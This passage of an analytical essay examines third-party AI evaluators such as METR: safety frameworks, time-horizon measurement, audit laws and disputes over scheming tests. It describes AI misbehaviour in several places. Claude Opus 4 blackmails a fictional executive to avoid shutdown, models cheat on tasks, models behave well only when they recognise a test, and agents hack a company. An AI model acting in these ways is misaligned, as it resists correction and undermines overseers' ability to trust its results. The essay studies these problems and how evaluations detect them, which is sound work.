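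Some people also cited the limits of METR's work to argue for new powers. The forecaster Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, told the subcommittee that METR had been able to investigate only one of several incidents, with six days on OpenAI's premises. His first recommendation was much greater transparency. Common Dreams quoted two legal experts who wanted a federal body that could compel documents and testimony and work with outside experts such as METR. An investigation whose terms are set by the developer can therefore help make the case for one whose terms are set by the public, as long as the investigators disclose what they could not see.

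### From a proposal to safety frameworks in law

METR's most influential idea is probably the safety framework. On 26 September 2023, when METR was still called ARC Evals, it described the basic components of "responsible scaling policies" and explained why it found them promising. Under such a policy, a developer says in advance how capable a model it can handle safely with its existing safeguards. If a model becomes more capable than that, the developer has to strengthen the safeguards or stop.

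Bengio and colleagues call such rules "if-then commitments". For example, if a model can meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon, then the developer will tighten security, restrict how people can use the model and monitor it in real time.

The dates make METR's influence hard to trace. Anthropic published a policy with the same name a week before METR published its proposal. The shared name makes it very unlikely that the two organisations had the idea independently, but we can't tell from the dates who had it first. Anthropic modelled its policy partly on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous germs. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own frameworks over the next eight months.

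At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 developers promised governments that they would publish safety frameworks, and many then did. METR's list of published policies includes those of Amazon, G42, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, and Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. The EU's code of practice now asks developers of the most capable models for a safety framework. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish one, and New York's RAISE Act has a similar requirement.

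| Step | Evidence for the link |
|---|---|
| METR's proposal and Anthropic's policy, September 2023 | Same name and same main idea, but Anthropic published first |
| From these to OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks | Similar content and timing |
| From companies' frameworks to the Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Similar content and timing |
| From Seoul to further companies' frameworks | Documented, since signatories had promised to publish them |
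| From companies' practice to the EU code and state laws | Fairly well documented, since Bengio and colleagues describe governments as formalising existing practices |
| From METR directly to those laws | Mostly timing and similar content |

There is therefore a good case that METR helped develop and spread the idea, but a weaker one that it caused the laws. Legislators could have taken the idea from the companies, from Seoul or from the many academics writing about it. They might also have required some kind of safety plan anyway, as governments do in other dangerous industries. But without existing frameworks, they would have had to invent the plan's contents or leave them to a regulator.

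A critic could accept that METR shaped policy and still think its influence was harmful. Bengio and colleagues find that frameworks differ in how they define levels of risk, how often they require tests, and what they commit the developer to do. They also note that there is no established way to check a developer's decision to accept a risk before a release. The critic could reasonably say that METR's idea gave developers a respectable document to point to while they kept the right to decide what counted as too dangerous.

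### Advice and staff

Between June 2023 and March 2025, METR sent comments to American officials on at least five subjects: AI accountability, NIST's guidance on generative AI, guidelines on misuse, reporting requirements for developers, and the White House's AI Action Plan. The submissions don't show whether anyone took METR's advice. To show influence, someone would have to compare the drafts with the final texts and check whether others had asked for the same changes.

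METR's work with regulators is somewhat better evidence. The Decoder reports that METR belongs to a NIST consortium, works with UK AISI and gives technical support to the European AI Office. The AI Office, which helps enforce the EU's rules on general-purpose AI, pays METR for its advice, so it presumably finds that advice useful. But the public record does not show which of the office's decisions METR has affected.

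Members of Congress have also asked evaluators for help in private. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* reported that METR's Ajeya Cotra would join Geoffrey Hinton and the physicist Max Tegmark in briefing senators for an hour on 16 September. This is what METR means by having trusted experts ready when political interest rises, but the invitation shows only that politicians thought METR was worth hearing.

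### Is it a rabbit or a duck?

Even a politician who listens carefully to an evaluator may learn little if the result is ambiguous. Leicht calls this the "rabbit-duck problem", after the drawing that can be seen as either animal. An evaluator typically reports that a model did something alarming under certain conditions. People who were already worried notice the behaviour, while others notice the conditions.

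Leicht thinks that both readings are often mistaken. A more capable model can usually do more harm, but that is alarming only if the model tends to cause harm or people can easily make it do so. But people also give models strange instructions in real life, and a model is not reassuring if a single bad prompt can make it behave dangerously. As long as each side can keep its own reading, they will struggle to agree on a threshold for regulation. Worried people will say that a model has crossed it, and sceptics will say that the test was a toy example.

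Leicht thinks publicity makes the problem worse. A finding that a model misbehaved in 1% of runs makes almost as good a headline as a finding that it misbehaved in half. Developers can also benefit from frightening results, because a model that can scheme sounds clever.

A dispute in 2025 followed this pattern closely. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers gave models access to a fictional man's emails, which revealed that he planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

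The result made headlines and came up in Congress. Most coverage did not make clear that the researchers had set out to produce blackmail. Aengus Lynch, the study's lead author, explained that if a model tried to email the CEO instead, the researchers added a line saying the CEO was on a plane. They kept closing off options until blackmail looked like the best one left. Lynch pointed out that nobody told the model to blackmail anyone, and that it could always have accepted being replaced.

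In July, researchers at UK AISI wrote that tests for scheming in AI models often relied on anecdotes, lacked control conditions and led to exaggerated interpretations. They compared the tests with 1970s research in which scientists, excited by the idea of talking to apes, read too much into chimpanzees' signs. David Sacks, then Donald Trump's AI adviser, took the critique as evidence of "a flawed methodology, effectively designed to grab headlines."

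UK AISI's researchers, however, wanted better experiments because they took the risk seriously, and they said that not all their criticisms applied to every paper. For example, they praised a study led by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood for its strong control condition. So even the critique was ambiguous in Leicht's sense, since some readers took it as a call for better science and others as proof that there was nothing to worry about.

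The disagreement is partly about how a harmless model would behave in the same test. Suppose two readers both think there is a 20% chance that a model would resort to blackmail in ordinary use, and that a model like that would do so in 95% of test runs. The first reader thinks the scenario is so contrived that a harmless model would also resort to blackmail 80% of the time. The second thinks a harmless model would do it only 5% of the time. After seeing one case of blackmail, the first reader should raise the 20% to about 23%, and the second to about 83%:

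first reader: (0.95 × 0.20) / (0.95 × 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.80) ≈ 0.23

second reader: (0.95 × 0.20) / (0.95 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80) ≈ 0.83

Both readers are reasonable. A good control condition would narrow their disagreement by showing how often models produce the same behaviour for harmless reasons, such as following what appear to be instructions. This is also why José Orallo, a researcher at Cambridge, objected to papers that report only one striking response. He wanted to know how likely the behaviour is, what makes it more likely and what mechanism produces it.

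This dispute only partly counts against third-party evaluators. The blackmail study came from a developer, and some of the most thorough criticism came from UK AISI, which is itself an evaluator. But third-party evaluators run similar tests. In most of its tests of Claude Opus 4, Apollo told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost", so a sceptic could dismiss those tests in the same way.

Leicht suggests that evaluators pay more attention to what models tend to do, and state whether a result concerns the present model or a future one. The Frontier Risk Report comes close to doing this. METR gave little weight to staged demonstrations and relied more on incidents from companies' real use of agents and on unprompted cheating in tasks. Futurism's *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced* (2026) describes an Anthropic agent that used a loophole despite instructions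 not to cheat. Such evidence is much harder to dismiss by saying that someone asked the model to misbehave.

Futurism's article opens by suggesting that rogue AI will become the norm, but further down it quotes METR's judgement that agents could not yet hide a large rogue deployment. A careful reader could therefore learn both parts of the finding, but someone who read only the headline would have missed the second. One article cannot show what the public as a whole believed.

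By the time of the Senate hearing, the rabbit-duck problem had become less important. The Hugging Face agents had broken into a real company, although a sceptic could still point out that they were taking a badly designed test. In Liu's account, the senators argued about China, liability and whether voluntary promises were enough, rather than whether the danger was staged. Clearer evidence can apparently settle that question and let politicians move on to others.

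### Warnings from experts

Critics close to ControlAI have a more basic objection, which is that people who want lawmakers to act should warn them directly. Events in September 2026 give this view some support.

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, left Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". NPR reported many responses, including from lawmakers of both parties. Within a week, Dario Amodei had called for a slower pace, Altman and Elon Musk had agreed, and Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, had demanded a classified briefing for all senators. The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act* credits Coxon with setting off the alarm. The Frontier Risk Report in May does not seem to have drawn a similar response, although METR had warned that rogue deployments would soon be harder to stop.

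This comparison is unfair to METR in one respect, because the Hugging Face break-in happened between the two and Congress had already reacted to it. Henrys reports in *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident as lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* that House members proposed two bills within days of OpenAI's disclosure in July. One would let officials order companies to shut down dangerous models, and the other would require independent security audits. The bills came before Coxon's resignation and before METR and Redwood had investigated, so in this case a real incident disclosed by the developer moved lawmakers before either a test result or a resignation did.

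Evidence about agents also troubled some lawmakers before Coxon spoke out. On 3 September, the sponsors of frontier AI laws in New York, Illinois and California cited recent reports of agents scheming to cheat on tests and hacking companies in a statement, *Lawmakers Behind Strictest US AI Laws Urge Tech Companies to Slow Down* (Gounardes, Bores and colleagues, 2026). However, these legislators had already written laws on the subject, so they needed less persuading than most.

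Coxon's warning also drew on the same events. He described the Hugging Face attack as a warning shot that had made it more viable for American companies to agree to slow down. If he had resigned a year earlier, the reaction might have been much weaker. Lawmakers may also have found him more credible than a campaigner who said the same thing, because he had worked at both companies and had just left the industry he was criticising.

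The warnings did not immediately produce a federal law either. In mid-September, senators were working on a bipartisan bill that would make companies test for catastrophic dangers and report them, but nobody had published its text. Trump rejected the alarm, and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, warned against emergency action. Warnings seem to get more of politicians' attention than test results do, but neither had ended their disagreement about what to do.

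Evaluators' staff can also give warnings. According to NPR, Cotra wrote that the Hugging Face hack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with incidents six months earlier. Cotra had helped to investigate, and this language is much stronger than METR normally uses in its reports. Readers who think the comparison is exaggerated may trust METR's measurements less.

Warnings also create demand for the facts that evaluators collect. In October, Coxon, Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, a former researcher at Google DeepMind, warned New York City Council about advanced AI. Representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta testified under oath at the same hearing. RTTNews' *AI Researchers Warn Of Catastrophic Risks During New York City Council Hearing* (2026) reports that council officials pressed the companies on whether they could quantify the risk of a catastrophe. A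 warning can persuade a legislator to ask that question, but someone still has to measure the risk, and the companies have an interest in the result.

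## Are the measurement tools worth having on their own?

Measuring the risk from an AI system requires knowing what the system can do. Evaluators have built several tools to test this, and some work on any model that the public can use, without the developer's help.

### How METR measures a time horizon

The best known of these tools is METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes in half of attempts. It comes from Kwa, West and colleagues' *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It is easier to understand than a score on an exam the reader hasn't seen, because most people have some idea of how much a programmer can do in an hour or a week.

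METR first measures how long each task takes people. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts. If one person takes 32 minutes and another takes 128, the task counts as 64 minutes long (the square root of 32 × 128), whereas the ordinary average would be 80. Some tasks have no reliable human times, so METR uses experts' estimates or times from quality checks.

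METR then runs a model six times on each of the same tasks, with software that lets the model use tools. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the process usually takes at least a week or two, partly because several people check suspicious runs for cheating.

The last step is to fit a curve to the results. The horizontal axis shows the logarithm of human time, so the distance from one hour to two is the same as from two hours to four. The vertical axis shows the model's chance of success. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and falls from nearly 100% on very short tasks to nearly 0% on very long ones:

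P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b × log₂(h / t)))

Here *t* is the human time for a task, *b* controls how steeply the chance of success falls each time tasks double in length, and *h* is the time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the logarithm is zero, so the chance of success is 50%.

In an invented example, a model gets these results:

| Human time for the task | Model's success rate |
|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 94% |
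| 16 minutes | 80% |
| 64 minutes | 50% |
| 256 minutes (about 4 hours) | 20% |
| 1,024 minutes (about 17 hours) | 6% |

A curve with *b* = 0.7 and *h* = 64 minutes fits them almost perfectly, so the model's time horizon is 64 minutes. The same curve gives an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes, a quarter as long. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) derives about the same ratio from METR's original results, but the gap can be much wider. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%.

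People often misread the measure. A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works, and models usually finish several times faster. The people METR times are also new to each task, so METR compares them to new hires or freelancers. An experienced employee who already knew the project would probably be faster, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model can replace two hours of that employee's work.

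A model's chance of success can also vary widely among tasks as long as its 50% horizon. When METR tested GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third of them and always failed on another third. Repeated attempts would therefore eventually solve only about two thirds of these tasks. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, five attempts would have solved 97%.

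### From seven months to four

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues reported that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that the trend might have sped up since 2024. They calculated that if the trend continued and the results carried over to real work, AI would be able to do many month-long software tasks within five years.

Progress has since been faster. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* puts the doubling time in METR's current fit, for models since 2023, at about 129 days (95% confidence interval 104 to 158). At that rate, a horizon grows about sevenfold in a year, compared with about threefold if it doubles every seven months.

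But METR has trouble measuring the best models' horizons. METR (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks in January, but it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 long ones. Claude Opus 4.6 came out the next month, with an estimated horizon of 12 hours and a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, as Lee (2026) pointed out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, at roughly 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

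A horizon becomes unstable when it is longer than most of the tasks. Suppose a model completes 90% of 4-hour tasks and 75% of 16-hour tasks, and there are no longer tasks to test it on. If METR extends the curve until it reaches 50%, the horizon is 64 hours. If the model completes 80% of the 16-hour tasks instead, the horizon is 171 hours. With 30 tasks of that length, one or two extra successes would be enough to cause that change. GPT-5.6 Sol had this problem in addition to its cheating.

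METR published a partial remedy on 20 November 2026, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but that models did worse when a task called for judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

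Outsiders have rerun METR's analysis, and the trend has held up better than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a blog post by ErnestScribbler (2026), allowed for uncertainty in the human times, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons rose by 28 to 47% when the analysis included people's failed attempts, and a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

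*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) dropped the assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Across 228 tasks and 26 models, difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, but rose steadily after that. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth in METR's chart may have required less progress than it appeared to.

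### Inspect and FrontierMath

Inspect is free, open-source software from UK AISI for running evaluations. The *Inspect* documentation divides a test into parts. One part holds the questions or tasks, another controls how the model attempts them and which tools it can use, and a third scores the answers. A researcher can change one part and keep the others, for instance by giving the same hacking exercise to a new model. Inspect also keeps logs, so a second person can see what the model did as well as its score.

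Several evaluators have found Inspect better than the software they had, though it doesn't measure anything by itself. Apollo Research had run tens of thousands of test samples on its own software. It switched to Inspect after a three-month trial, partly to avoid duplicating other people's work, as it explains in *Apollo is adopting Inspect*. METR moved to Inspect when it introduced its larger set of tasks in January 2026. UK AISI also maintains a shared collection of tests that run on Inspect, including most of the benchmarks that developers commonly report.

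Shared software makes it easier for one organisation to repeat another's test, which matters in a field where nobody can look up the right answer. A fault in Inspect could affect everyone's results at once, but its users can check the code for faults.

FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of mathematics problems, is an ordinary benchmark with answers that software can check. Its hardest, research-level problems form Tier 4. When Epoch launched that tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that its scores can no longer distinguish the best models from one another.

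For 14 months, Tier 4 let people clearly see a very fast change. OpenAI's funding and access to problems complicated the earlier tiers, as the dispute over o3's score showed. But any outsider can test a public model's mathematical ability by giving it new problems.

### What a developer has to supply

Evaluators can use some of these tools without asking a developer for anything special, but others depend entirely on its cooperation:

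| Tool | What it can reveal | What the developer has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon of a public model | Length of software tasks it can complete | Nothing beyond ordinary access |
| FrontierMath on a public model | Skill at hard mathematics | Nothing beyond ordinary access |
| Inspect | Depends on the test | Nothing, if the model is public |
| Time horizon of an unreleased model | The same, but earlier | Early access |
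| Review of a model's raw reasoning | Whether it cheats or holds back | The model's private notes |
| Study of how far AI speeds up research | The pace of progress inside a company | Internal scores, records and interviews |

The objection about reputational cover largely doesn't apply to tests of public models, as METR's work on DeepSeek's models showed. The developer also can't suppress a poor result. METR says it publishes any estimate it can stand behind once the model is public.

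The drawback of this freedom is that the results come late. A company may use a model internally for months before anyone outside can test it, and some internal models never reach the public. Ordinary users also can't see the full reasoning of most leading models. When METR tested GPT-5 before its release, OpenAI's cooperation let METR use another AI model to review GPT-5's reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), this review caught many cases of cheating and helped METR judge that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions about anything that might have made the results misleading.

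METR's November 2026 study of Anthropic shows how a public tool and private access can work together. Epoch publishes a Capabilities Index that combines results from many benchmarks into one score, and Anthropic has its own version. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR used Anthropic's version to find the near-doubling in the company's pace. Rodriguez notes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the scores covered three internal models better than any the public had seen. Outsiders using the same method with access only to public models would have had to wait for those three to be released.

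They would also have had trouble finding the cause. METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the speedup, but Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that figure. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), one sceptic of rapid self-improvement wrote that the report "is missing too much". Readers have to trust METR's judgement on this point, and trust that Anthropic didn't redact anything merely because it was embarrassing. So the critics' worry about reputational cover applies to this sort of study, but hardly at all to a time horizon that anyone with enough money could measure again.

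### Tests wear out

Sceptics have several objections to the tools themselves, which would apply even if developers had no influence over evaluators. One is that the tests stop working within a year or two. FrontierMath's hardest tier lasted 14 months, and METR's larger set of tasks became unreliable for the best model a little over three months after METR introduced it. METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) already described plans for new measures because models could do so many of the old tasks.

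This will probably keep happening. If a new set of tasks included some 16 times longer than the current horizon, the horizon would have to double four times to reach them. That would have taken 28 months at the pace METR reported in March 2025, but only about 17 months at the current pace.

Longer tasks are also expensive to time. Suppose METR wanted 30 tasks that each take a month of full-time work, or about 160 hours, and paid three people $150 an hour to do each one. The timing alone would cost about $2.2 million, and many of the people would probably fail or give up. METR can afford to spend that much, but most academic groups can't.

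METR has also tried measures without a natural ceiling. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and an AI agent would achieve the same improvement. The AI is the better value only below that budget. METR tried this on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where people spend very roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. Six AI models had horizons between $0 and $3,300. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, found real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%.

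This kind of test can stay useful for longer because further improvement is usually possible. But it is hard to know how much human effort went into past improvements, and one contest is weak evidence about other research.

Even when a test becomes too easy, its scores still record past progress. FrontierMath can't rank today's best models, but its scores show how quickly models went from solving almost none of its problems to solving almost all of them. Researchers can also test models on problems that nobody has solved, since a model can't have memorised the answers. Rodriguez mentions that AI helped settle a mathematical problem that had been open for 87 years. However, researchers can't easily turn such successes into a score.

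### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, undermines some tools more than others. A time horizon measures what a model can do, so awareness distorts the result only if the model deliberately does badly. Developers mostly train models to score as high as they can, and so far METR has had more trouble with models that cheat to raise their scores than with models that underperform on purpose. Metavert reports METR's finding that at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours were illegitimate.

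A model's awareness of being tested is a bigger problem for tests of what it tends to do. Suppose a model would sabotage 4% of its jobs in ordinary use, but recognises three quarters of tests and behaves perfectly in those. An evaluator will see sabotage in only 1% of the tests. The evaluator can recover the 4% figure by excluding the tests the model recognised, but only if the model's notes mention recognising them. Apollo had the same difficulty with GPT-5.6 Sol, which was less likely than an earlier model to mention that it was being evaluated, for reasons Apollo couldn't determine.

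Evaluators can respond by making tests more realistic, studying how models behave in real use, or looking inside a model for signs that it has recognised a test. The last two usually require the developer's help, unless anyone can download the model. If models keep getting better at recognising tests, evaluators will probably depend more on developers to measure behaviour, though they can still measure many skills on their own.

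### Do the results carry over to real work?

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers or cause a catastrophe. The tasks are artificial. Software scores them, they involve no other agents, resources are seldom scarce, and a mistake rarely ruins the whole attempt. Witkin also objects that METR timed a small and biased sample of people. METR acknowledges most of these differences from real work, and has found that models do much worse when people judge the quality of the whole result than when automatic checks score it.

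Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, adds that 50% is a low bar, because a business usually needs a system that works nearly every time. METR replies that it would need many more tasks to measure a 99% horizon, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. It expects a similar trend at higher reliability, since the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates. I think the 50% level matters more for assessing danger than for business, because a criminal who can tolerate failure may be satisfied with a model that works half the time.

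Developers now publish figures that allow a more direct comparison. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmarks greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that AI can do. By OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its agents' estimated success rose as follows:

| Human time for the research task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
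|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

A logistic curve through the middle of each range gives a rough 50% horizon of 51 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. In May, METR estimated a horizon of around 16 hours for the best models on cleaner tasks, so Naam is right that the real horizon is much shorter. But by this estimate the real horizon doubled in about five months, which is close to METR's trend.

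By the same method, though, the 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16, which fits Naam's finding that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. These figures are rough, because they extend the curve to tasks much shorter than those in the data, and OpenAI's staff may have given agents harder work as the agents improved. If the pattern is real, agents' ability to do longer tasks some of the time is improving much faster than their reliability. METR's headline number would then be a fair guide to how fast that ability is growing, but a poor guide to how fast agents are becoming reliable.

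Success rates at OpenAI also varied with the type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. A single horizon can't capture these differences. METR itself expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude.

### Scores as targets and advertising

A test becomes less informative when developers train their models to do well on it. *How to game the METR plot* argues that developers are trying to improve on the kind of task METR measures. Reinforcement learning works best where software can check the answer, and METR's tasks also need automatic checking, so even without cheating, scores can rise faster than general ability. The weak results on judgement in METR's November update suggest that this has happened to some extent.

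The same post makes a more radical claim, that METR's exponential trend follows almost automatically from fitting a logistic curve. The curve largely determines how many extra hours a model gains by solving one more task, but not how many months pass before a model can solve that task. If progress had stalled, METR's line would have gone flat, whatever curve METR used.

METR's chart has also become advertising. The Indian Express's *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes OpenAI and Anthropic competing for the longest horizon, and investors studying the chart for signs of the boom speeding up or slowing down. It adds that people exaggerate only slightly when they say the chart is holding up the world's stock market. METR set out to warn people about dangerous abilities, but a long horizon is also evidence to customers and investors that a product is powerful.

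A long horizon makes a developer look capable rather than careful, so the chart doesn't provide reputational cover in the usual sense. For people who want AI development to stop, it could be worse than cover, since it may attract money that speeds development up. But they would have to show that the chart added to the boom, which had many other causes, including large sales.

Developers would still advertise their models without independent tests. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* describes the graphs that OpenAI published with a new model in November 2026 as somewhat selected to make the model look good, and some of the graphs included only OpenAI's own models. Buyers and officials are better off with at least some scores that the developer didn't choose.

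### Who has used the tools, and for what?

Forecasters have used METR's figures to revise their views in both directions. In early 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research saw reasonably good arguments that horizons might reach eight hours by that August. They didn't, and in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) concluded that progress was probably somewhat faster than the historical rate, but without very large jumps. So the chart can also calm people, which Marcus's complaint about panic overlooks.

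METR relied on the trend when its measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol was too uncertain to use. Fox notes in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that other experts build on the chart to forecast AI's abilities, reliability and economic effects.

A more important use of these tools may be in Anthropic's own safety framework. Anthropic plans stronger security and monitoring by the time AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. It said in August that it hadn't reached that point, then invited METR to check. A threshold like this depends on accurate measurement, but METR's estimate of the overall speedup ranges from 1.3 to 3 times, which is too wide to show whether Anthropic has reached it. Anthropic could defend either answer unless it says in advance how it will handle that uncertainty.

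Businesses seem to want other evidence before they trust AI with important work. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, from Faster, Please!, argues that even the record set by Claude Mythos Preview won't by itself persuade American companies to hand over control. They have good reason to wait, since the 80% horizon is usually much lower.

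## Does voluntary evaluation prepare binding rules or take their place?

Legislators who want to require outside testing need tests that work and people who can run them. Defenders of evaluators therefore expect today's voluntary work to make binding rules easier to pass. Critics expect it to replace such rules, because they think it uses up money and attention, lets companies claim that oversight already exists, and gets people used to alarming results that lead to no action.

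### What each side should expect to see

If voluntary evaluation prepares the way for binding rules, as its defenders claim, we would expect lawmakers to cite existing evaluators when explaining why a mandate is practical. We would expect opponents to object that evaluators are too few or their methods too immature, an objection that would gradually weaken as the field grows. We would also expect some voluntary schemes to become compulsory within a few years.

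If the critics are right, we would expect companies and sympathetic politicians to cite voluntary evaluation as a reason not to legislate, bills to lose their compulsory parts before they pass, and officials to react less and less to alarming test results.

Counting new laws isn't enough to tell whether voluntary evaluation leads to binding rules or replaces them, because evaluators could help one legislature pass a weak mandate and help another government avoid a strong one. It also matters what each law requires, who chooses the evaluator, and what happens after a bad finding.

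### The Illinois mandate

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) in July 2026. It is the first American state law to require regular outside audits of frontier AI developers.

Sources disagree on whether another state required audits before Illinois did. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reported that New York already required a single audit once a developer was large enough to fall under its law. But Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) finds no equivalent requirement in New York or California law, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) agrees. The law firms are more likely to be right, because they compared the three laws for clients who have to obey them.

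The Illinois audits start in 2028. They apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Each year, these developers must hire an outside auditor to check whether they have met the Act's main requirements, including publishing and following a safety framework. The auditor can see unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act, along with any other material the auditor reasonably needs.

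The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The Act doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether Accenture's business of helping companies use Claude would stop it from auditing Anthropic.

A developer in Illinois must publish the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it and explain the nature of any permitted redactions. The developer therefore can't suppress an unfavourable audit, which is a real improvement on arrangements like Anthropic's lowest access tier, where the company has to approve a report before anyone can publish it.

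The consequences of a bad audit are mild, and the Act doesn't let officials stop a release because of one. The state's attorney general can sue a developer that skips its audit or breaks its own framework, but the penalty is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company the Act covers, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue.

The auditor also checks whether a developer complies with the Act, which is a narrower question than whether its model is dangerous. The developer sets its own danger thresholds and can comply by keeping to them, even if they are too high. OpenAI told METR that it used "a holistic process" to decide whether a model belonged in its "High" category, and a framework that described such a process might still satisfy the Act.

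An auditor could probably challenge some weak arguments, because the Act bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. METR's complaint about Anthropic's survey of 16 employees might fall under this ban. But the Act exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith, so Anthropic could defend a lot of poor reasoning.

### Voluntary schemes in California and Connecticut

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 813 on 9 September 2026. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency has until January 2028 to work out how to designate independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are auditors that the state recognises as expert in assessing AI risks. The agency must also have procedures for suspending them, for example over a conflict of interest.

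The law creates a supply of recognised auditors, but it states explicitly that no developer has to hire an IVO or undergo an audit.

Its companion, AB 1405, sets up a public registry of AI auditors by 2029. Kalkar and colleagues write that auditors must register, but the official digest, which CalMatters publishes, describes the registry as "allowing" them to. Any duty to register would fall on auditors, not developers.

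SB 813 could still affect developers in court, because having had an audit under the state's standards is relevant, though not decisive, if someone sues over harm from an AI system. Connecticut took a similar approach in May 2026. Kalkar and colleagues report that its HB 5222 created a pilot in which the state can approve up to five IVOs to check AI systems against its risk standards. Companies that pass can use the result as "evidentiary support" in civil cases.

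These provisions encourage companies to seek an audit without requiring one. An audit that protects a company's reputation could then also protect it from legal liability. If a jury overestimates how many dangerous flaws an IVO catches, a negligent company could escape damages that it ought to pay. California's wording allows plaintiffs to explain how little an audit covered, so the outcome will depend on how well lawyers and judges understand audits.

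The history of SB 813 partly fits the critics' prediction. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) noted that several California bills had proposed independent audits and that none of these requirements had become law. The version of the bill it examined in July would have created a seven-member commission to write safety standards for AI systems. By September, the bill no longer included the commission and had a new clause under which no developer has to undergo an audit.

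However, technology trade associations opposed the July version, even though it too left audits voluntary. They presumably didn't see it as a convenient substitute for regulation. They may have feared that courts would start to expect audits, or that a later legislature would require them.

### Promises and proposals in Washington

The White House accord of late September 2026 is the clearest case for the critics. CNBC describes it as a one-page voluntary agreement that Donald Trump called "morally binding". It makes each company responsible for developing its own technology safely and encourages companies to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. Trump praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing".

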